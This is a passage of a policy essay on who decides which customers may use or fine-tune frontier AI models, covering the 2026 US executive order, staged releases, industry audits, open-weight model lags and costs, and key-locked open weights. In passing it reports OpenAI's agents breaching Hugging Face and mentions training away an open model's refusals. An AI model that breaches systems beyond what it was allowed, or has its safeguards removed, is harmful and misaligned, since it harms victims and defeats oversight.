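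An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays it. A firm that buys its own certificate can shop around for a lenient assessor, and an assessor paid by a developer has a reason to please that developer. The assessor also needs the authority to see evidence. After OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. An assessor certifying a small firm would mostly need the firm's own records, but to find out whether a developer had refused the firm unfairly, it would need the developer's files. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that developers won't give much access to those files unless a law requires it.

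Licensing changes the consequences of a mistake. Suppose three developers each run the check from the earlier invented example, which stops 9 of 10 harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of 9,990 honest ones. Suppose also that everyone applies to all three and that the checks' errors are independent.

| | Three developers decide separately | One regulator decides for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants who can't get in anywhere | About 1 | About 500 |
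| Harmful applicants who get in somewhere, of 10 | About 2.7 | 1 |

In practice, three developers would often have trouble with the same unfamiliar document, so the gap would be narrower. Still, a license is easiest to justify for a model so dangerous that one bad customer anywhere could cause a disaster. Licensing decisions also need a much better appeals process than a single developer's decisions do, because a firm refused a license has nowhere else to go.

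### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government then "collaborate" to choose those partners. The order doesn't mention fine-tuning.

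Involving the government has advantages. The NSA may know that a security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a check of passports and business records could easily miss. Officials can also favor customers a developer would never put first. For example, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

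But as Just Security pointed out, the order never defines a trusted partner, and it doesn't specify how long early access lasts or on what terms everyone else gets the model afterward. WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A utility with 15 employees probably can't negotiate over those requests the way a large bank can.

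The order also rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that officials overlook can't sue to enforce it, even though it mentions rural hospitals.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". There were roughly 20 partners, and OpenAI didn't name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. The company said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default" but accepted it as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

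The administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by July 8, 12 days after the preview began, so most customers lost less than two weeks of use. No customer could fine-tune the model during the preview, and OpenAI hasn't publicly offered it for fine-tuning since.

It is hard to tell how much expertise went into the request. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own model. The company concluded that the strongest version, Sol, fell below OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, because Sol found the beginnings of an attack in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working one. Officials may have had intelligence that OpenAI lacked. But Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS relayed the interview).

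Khan worked for the other party, but some of the president's allies were unhappy too. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained of an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that restricting access could undercut the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A policy that divides an administration this publicly can change with the next appointment, so it is hard for companies to plan around.

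### Was the White House choosing the customers?

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had gone further and were dictating which companies could get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their cybersecurity programs, Glasswing and Daybreak, and had often included major business customers. Constantin took the report to mean that both partner lists now required government approval (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

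The White House denied it. An official told CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, and the administration described participation as voluntary.

These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an official who never signs an approval can still object to a name on a list. OpenAI had good reason to take such an objection seriously, since two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview the government had used an export order to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument and calls the export order an "implicit threat". The Center is a longstanding opponent of the administration, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the June export order as involuntary licensing in practice.

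Ambiguity about who decides may be worse for a company left off the list than an explicit license requirement. The company can't easily find out who refused it, because the developer can point to the government and officials can reply that they approve nothing. American courts can review a federal agency's formal decision, but a company that no agency has formally refused has very little to challenge in court.

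Governments could play favorites just as developers could, though in a different way. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this happened. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts while it decided when Anthropic's models could return, and no developer would trust a competitor in that position to be fair.

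Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection would hold even if every choice had been correct, for the same reason that a developer's good decisions don't satisfy a laboratory it has turned down.

### Rules that only some companies had seen

The order called for a framework explaining how the voluntary reviews would work. The administration completed it on August 1 and declined to publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that those not invited remained uninformed, and that nobody could say which partners would qualify for early access.

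This led to the incumbency objection, that secret rules protect companies that are already ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that has read the rules can design its model and security to meet them, while one that hasn't must guess. Axios reported that models under review would have to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Large developers already have such facilities, but a small developer that learns of the requirement late might have to postpone its release by months.

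The objection has limits. Fortune (2026) found that various smaller companies did attend the August meeting. Only a few developers make models near the threshold, so it was sensible to ask them whether the procedure would work. The government also has to keep some of its cyber tests secret, or developers could train their models to look harmless on them. But none of this explains why the government kept the application process secret too, since it could have published the eligibility rules, a contact address and a deadline without revealing anything about the tests.

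Unlike small developers, would-be customers wanted to know how to get early use of a model, not how the government would review it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner membership in September as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported that companies were confused about how it worked. A business refused by Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can at least look up which certificates it lacks.

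The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had seen it. No public version appears to have come out by early December.

### The September accord

By autumn the administration was also trying a more collective approach, the closest to an industry standard. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Some experts, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that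 self-policing deserved so much faith.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for each company to hire its auditor and January 31, 2027 for it to have minimum standards for its controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors are to monitor the safety of models, while the companies' own controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't cover how a company chooses which customers can use or customize its models.

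### Do any laws or standards say who may fine-tune?

None of the main laws and proposals appears to have regulators or standards bodies decide who may customize frontier models. Toh and Jain observe that existing rules set duties for developers as models become more capable, but barely address who else may have those capabilities.

The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and gives the developer of such a model extra duties. The accompanying code of practice mentions vetting API users as one possible safeguard but doesn't list who should pass. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A hospital group training a model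 on 5,000 radiology reports would use a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines determine who is responsible for a modified model, but they leave the developer free to refuse the modification.

American bills mostly concern the release of models. The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address some of the problems it sees. It wants the law to let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review. Its account of the bills doesn't mention fine-tuning. In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as a plan for governing the most capable systems.

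Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators wouldn't need a license (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). As reported, the draft protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials but doesn't protect customers from arbitrary decisions by developers. Court proceedings wouldn't suit thousands of fine-tuning applications, but the same principle could apply on a smaller scale, with the developer having to give evidence for a refusal.

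Standards bodies haven't settled the question either. Companies can get certified for data security, but there seems to be no recognized standard for judging whether a fine-tuning customer is trustworthy. A developer that wanted to rely on outside certification now would have to combine a security certificate with its own checks.

### A small firm under the three-tier proposal

Toh and Jain's proposal comes closest to filling this gap. It would have public institutes or a standards body run three access tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and allows anonymous use. Tier 2 is for research and business, and requires registration and identity checks that get stricter as models get stronger. Tier 3 is for the strongest models and the most dangerous uses, and is open only to vetted organizations.

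Four features of an AI system each point to a tier, and the highest one applies:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here C is the system's capability, A is how independently it acts, D is how serious a failure in its field would be, and S combines its declared purpose with the evidence that it is safe.

An eight-person company that sells software to small electric utilities might want to fine-tune a mid-range model to turn inspectors' notes into repair lists, which an engineer then checks. The model rates Tier 2 for capability and, because it only answers prompts, Tier 1 for autonomy. But Toh and Jain class systems for "critical infrastructure control" as high-consequence. If an assessor decides that repair lists count as such control, D and S are both Tier 3, and the overall tier is max(2, 1, 3, 3) = 3. Otherwise, D and S are both Tier 2, and the overall tier is max(2, 1, 2, 2) = 2.

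The firm's access could depend on how one person reads the word "control". In Tier 2 it would register and prove its identity, which might take an afternoon. In Tier 3 it would need a structured agreement, full logging and approval of its organization and purpose. At present it could simply pay to fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash. The proposal includes no appeal, fee or deadline, so the firm couldn't tell how long a wrong classification would last or what it would cost to correct.

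Even a correct classification wouldn't settle whether the firm may train the model, because Toh and Jain's only rule for fine-tuning is that it "depends on tier". They also give a formula for the permitted breadth of access, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where B falls as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases and rises with evidence of safety. But the proposal gives no values for B, so two assessors could accept the formula and reach opposite decisions about the same firm.

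Reassessment after retraining could be the biggest expense. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of an open-weight model doesn't carry over to versions that others have fine-tuned. An assessor who applied this to hosted models too might want to examine every new version. If the firm retrained its model monthly and each assessment cost $5,000, it would pay $60,000 a year, or $7,500 per employee. Assessing every version would be unnecessary for most hosted fine-tuning, because the developer can screen each one automatically and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

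Toh and Jain concede that limiting access to the strongest models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and rely on a broad Tier 2 to soften this. The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 therefore matters more to the Ohio firm than anything else in the scheme. A published list of examples on each side of that boundary would help more than the formula does.

### What a new decision-maker could fix

An outside decision-maker would most help applicants who compete with the developer. The contract-review start-up from the earlier example could show its security and training data to an assessor without needing a rival's approval. A certificate accepted by several developers would also cut repeated paperwork. A regulator acting under a statute would have to follow a procedure that courts can enforce.

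Other problems would remain if a government made the decision. A government can also keep its criteria secret, consult the firms it already knows and favor its friends. It is more likely than a developer to exclude people by nationality, as the June export order did. A regulator would probably be slower, too. Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's newest fast model for only about ten weeks, so a 30-day review of each customer would have taken more than 40% of that time.

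A license also wouldn't make any developer sell fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service because it sees too little demand, and a regulator's approval to fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra would be no use to a customer if OpenAI doesn't offer the service. Only a duty to supply would change that, and the regulator would then have to set prices and decide how much computing power and technical support OpenAI must provide. Courts have been reluctant to decide such terms.

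Dividing the work looks better than giving it all to one body. An accredited assessor could check each applicant's identity, ownership and security once. The developer would still screen the training job, because it has the data and the weights. An outside reviewer would hear disputes. A regulator could reserve licensing for the few models that a single customer could use to cause a catastrophe, under a law that sets out who qualifies and how to challenge a refusal.

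Developers could try part of this without waiting for Congress. The companies that signed the September accord are due to have external auditors by the end of December. Those that restrict customization would need to write down their criteria, and could then ask the auditor to check whether they followed them in a sample of refused applications.

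## Do open-weight models make up for exclusion?

Open-weight models make up for exclusion in most narrow jobs. A customer whom no developer will approve can download an open model about three months behind the best closed one and train it without permission. But this doesn't help a researcher who has to study a particular closed model. The supply of new open models also depends heavily on a few Chinese companies and increasingly on the Chinese government.

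### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on December 3 using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score. It took the best open model's score and looked back to the first day that a publicly available closed model matched it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

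The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

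Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open models in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months previously.

| What the test measures | Date | How far the best open model trails |
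|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, American open models only (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, judged from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

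These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. At that rate, Kimi would be about six months behind. Part of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly, which would hurt customers who rent a model but not those who run it properly. The general gap also shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. On that date, Kimi was three months behind.

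All these measurements compare models as their developers released them. A customer who wants to train a model needs to know how the open models compare with the closed ones that some customers are allowed to train. On Epoch AI's scores, the result of that comparison is surprising.

| Model | Who may train it | Epoch AI's score before any fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers, until January 6 | 137.6 |
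| o4-mini | Any Microsoft cloud customer | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft invites | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | Anyone | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Any Google cloud customer | 156.3 |

The difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 is well within the margin of error, and Moonshot has since released two stronger generations of Kimi. A company that Microsoft doesn't invite to train GPT-5 can therefore start from a better model than invited companies do, but it misses out on a service that runs the training for it.

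### Can a fine-tuned open model match the frontier?

On a narrow task with good examples, a customized open-weight model can often make up for exclusion. MedSlice, the project on dividing up clinical notes, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 487 notes. The model beat GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines how much of the selected text is right with how much of the right text the model finds. The score fell to 0.85 on an external test set, so a model trained on one hospital's notes may do worse on another's. Ohio State University's chemistry models, which beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many tasks, also support the case for customizing smaller models, as does GlobalFoundries' result with Nova 2 Lite, which is closed but modest in size.

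The weakness of this evidence is its age. The closed models in those comparisons date from 2023 to 2025, and none of the three projects tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Whether the results would hold for newer models depends on why the small model won. A stronger model still wouldn't have been trained on GlobalFoundries' private code. The same applies to a hospital's house style, although a frontier model can learn much of that from examples in the prompt. Chemistry questions are different, because general progress in science and reasoning has probably erased much of the older fine-tuned models' lead.

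For work that needs general ability, whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends on how hard the task is. Mozilla puts the dividing line at tasks that take a person about eight hours. Either kind of model will do for shorter tasks, but closed models do better on tasks of eight to twelve hours. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, without further training, could already do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic commercially successful.

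A hospital group could settle this question for itself fairly cheaply by having radiologists compare 200 pairs of drafts, without knowing which draft came from a tuned open model and which from a prompted frontier model. If they preferred each model's drafts about equally often, the measured preference rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the difference is worth paying for.

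### What one project would cost

Suppose the hospital group wants to adapt GLM-5.3 to write radiology impressions. It has 20,000 past reports of about 1,000 tokens each. Training on them three times uses about 60 million tokens, and the group expects to need ten such training runs to get a satisfactory model. The adapted model will then draft 200,000 impressions a year, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output.

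Some of the prices in the example are real. CloudPrice's *GLM 5.3* lists eight companies that serve the model, with prices starting at $1.26 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. The example assumes that a host charges 1.5 times as much for a tuned version, as Google does for Gemini, and that hosted training costs $6 per million tokens, an old OpenAI price. The other figures are invented: $4 an hour to rent an Nvidia H200 chip, $50,000 for three months of an engineer's time, and $25,000 for radiologists to spend 100 hours checking the data and results.

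The model's size determines how many chips the group has to rent. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so serving the model takes a standard eight-chip machine. Training with two bytes per weight takes two of these machines for perhaps 12 hours per attempt.

| First-year cost | GLM-5.3, hosted training, pay per token | GLM-5.3 on rented chips | A small open model on one rented chip |
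|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer and radiologists | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Ten training attempts | $3,600 | $7,680 | $480 |
| Serving 200,000 reports | About $900 | $280,320 | $35,040 |
| Total | About $79,500 | $363,000 | About $110,500 |

Training is the cheapest part of every version. The expensive parts are people and, if the customer wants a private copy of a large model, chips that run even when no one is using them. The group would have to process about 61 million reports a year before its own eight-chip machine became cheaper than paying by the token. If chips cost twice as much, the middle column would rise by $288,000 and the first wouldn't change. But the option in the first column is only available if a host will run the group's tuned version alongside other customers' models. Otherwise the small model is the sensible choice, and MedSlice suggests it may be good enough.

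The hospital group could afford any of the three. A ten-person start-up could afford the first, since most of the $79,500 is pay for an engineer it may already employ. The professor and three doctoral students would do the work themselves and have no users to serve, so their bill could be as low as $3,600. The laboratory in Minsk is worse off because foreign hosting companies may refuse it too. It could still train a small model if it found a single chip locally.

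Customers who train an open model also have to do their own safety screening or go without, a drawback the table leaves out. OpenAI and Microsoft do this screening for their fine-tuning customers.

### When a download isn't enough

The best open models are also the largest. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of more than 14 H200 chips, and running the model takes additional memory. Few universities have that much hardware to spare. A group that can't rent it has to use a smaller model, so it lags further behind the frontier than the headline figure suggests.

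Some customers can't use Chinese models, whatever the license allows. A software firm's client may forbid them by contract, or a government may bar them from public systems. Such a firm has to use Ergo instead, which adds 84 days to its lag on Raschka's measure. Before December 1, it would have had to use an even older model.

Most of the fine-tuning research that CSET counted used open models. But even if an open model such as Kimi outperformed every closed model, that wouldn't help researchers who want to know how training changes a particular commercial model.

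### Will the supply last?

Companies that release open models can stop, and governments can tell them to. Copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, so the danger is to future models. If nobody released a better open model for a year, Kimi's lag would grow from 93 days to 458, or about 15 months. That is close to the 17-month gap between GPT-6 Astra and the OpenAI models that ordinary customers can now train.

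Z.ai tightened its license terms in August. GLM-5.2 had the MIT license, which lets anyone do almost anything with the model. GLM-5.3 has its own license, which noze's *GLM-5.3* describes as nearly the same with one added condition. Companies that sell others access to the model for prompting or fine-tuning must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if their revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

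The clause applies to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not to the hospital group or the start-up, which may train GLM-5.3 freely and sell products built on it. A hospital that buys all its computing from one of those three companies might find the model unavailable there and would have no way to learn why. Z.ai would be using the same kind of unreviewed discretion that critics object to at OpenAI, but over cloud companies rather than customers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a version less than half the size, still has the MIT license.

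China's government is a bigger uncertainty. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through an API, website or app. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The consultation closed on November 15.

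According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft restricts a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. The article concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro escape the restriction because their weights are already public.

But an unreleased model isn't in the public domain. The next Kimi would very likely meet one of the three thresholds, and its release would then depend on how officials apply the simplified licensing. Companies already have to register some transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that by October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. That is encouraging because it shows that companies can get through,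 but it also means that an open release now has to go through a government procedure, and officials could start using it to refuse releases. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Pressure also comes from the United States. Trivium China, a research firm, said in July that Washington was moving to limit the entry of Chinese open models just as Beijing was moving to limit their spread abroad. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer but decided against it. The dispute continued in October, when China's commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

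Commercial success could also shrink the supply of open-weight models. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that can charge those prices has a growing reason to keep its weights private. Ergo makes the supply a little safer because it gives customers one strong open model that doesn't depend on Beijing.

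### An argument that cuts both ways

Good open models weaken both the case against gatekeeping and the case for it. If a refused start-up can train an open model that is nearly as good as the frontier one, the refusal does it little harm. But a refused criminal can train the same model, so the refusal doesn't protect the public much either. If open models are far behind, refusals badly hurt the start-up but do protect the public.

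Open-weight models such as Kimi can weaken both the complaint about exclusion and the safety case for vetting, but people on each side tend to mention only the effect that helps them. A critic can't easily claim both that Kimi makes vetting useless and that being shut out is ruinous. A developer has the same problem if it tells a competition court that an excluded start-up has plenty of substitutes and tells the public that its vetting keeps dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands.

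Whether a gate is still worth having after the gap narrows depends partly on what it costs to run. Take the earlier hypothetical check on 10,000 applicants, which stops 9 harmful ones and wrongly refuses 500 honest ones. Suppose each refusal of a harmful applicant prevents $1 million of damage, and each refusal of an honest one costs $10,000. The check prevents $9 million of harm and causes $5 million, a net benefit of $4 million before running costs. If a new open model halves both the harm prevented and the harm caused, the net benefit falls to $2 million. At $300 per applicant, or $3 million in all, the check was worth running before the open model appeared but isn't afterward.

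A gate's protection and its burden on excluded businesses won't shrink together. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, so at present a gate on cyber skills probably protects more, and burdens an ordinary business less, than a general index suggests. Developers of open models can widen that difference on purpose. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

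However, the six-month lag between open-weight and closed models overstates how much vetting protects against misuse. An October report from Epoch AI describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who runs that model privately faces no monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. A closed model that is six months ahead but has filters and a developer watching for misuse may well be less useful to him.

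Open models also help people whom vetting excludes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, whom the article also quotes, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The hospital example is the better guide to how much open models help, because a free model is much less useful to a defender who has nobody to run it.

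The hospital group loses little by training GLM-5.3 for its radiology reports instead of a frontier model, and excluding it from the frontier model would protect nobody. The decision is harder for long, difficult tasks such as running experiments, where closed models recently went from failing almost everything to succeeding most of the time in one generation. Open-weight models that are even three months behind may not yet have made such a jump. In that case, exclusion is a large loss to an honest laboratory and a large protection against a dishonest one.

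### Locked capabilities in open weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, open-weight models that restrict some abilities to key holders. Everyone downloads the same weights, which work as an ordinary model. A customer with a secret key can rearrange some of those weights to get a second model with extra abilities.

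The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a small part of the network, either an attention head or a single neuron, with a similar part in another layer. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. An earlier method put a password in the prompt, but attackers could bypass it by fine-tuning the model on a few demonstrations of the locked behavior.

Swapping parts of a finished model would simply break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the beginning. In the first stage, the movable 5% learns only from the errors of the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learns equally from the errors of both. The public model therefore learns to depend on the part that never moves. In the second stage, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the movable part on the restricted material, minimizing

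L = L_private + β · KL

L_private is the keyed model's error on the restricted material, KL measures how far the public model's predictions on ordinary text have drifted, and β sets the penalty for that drift. A higher β protects the public model but reduces how much the keyed model can learn.

The method worked in small tests. The keyed model recalled all 400 made-up facts it was taught, while the public model recalled none. In another test, the keyed model learned to follow instructions well enough to win more than 85% of comparisons, against about 15% for the public model. It also learned Spanish, while the public model's Spanish did not improve. The lock resisted attempts to extract the hidden abilities by fine-tuning or with part of the key. The extra training cost can be as low as about 5%.

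The larger of the two test models had 650 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GLM-5.3, and Spanish is only a stand-in for something like advanced virology. A lock that hides a language may not hide a skill that a clever attacker can rebuild from general knowledge. It also wouldn't stop someone who has the dangerous training data from training the public model on it directly.

If the method did work at full size, it would suit some excluded customers very well. A foreign ministry could run the restricted version on its own machines and train it further on its secrets, and no export order could cut off its access. But the ministry would need a key, so the developer would again decide whom to trust. The developer would have less control afterward than it has over a hosted model, because it couldn't monitor what key holders do. The key is also tiny compared with the model, so one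 careless or dishonest customer could post it online, permanently unlocking every copy of the weights. A developer that understood this risk would probably give keys to even fewer customers than it now admits to its hosted tiers. Everyone else could still download and train the public version, which they can't do with GPT-6.2 Astra.
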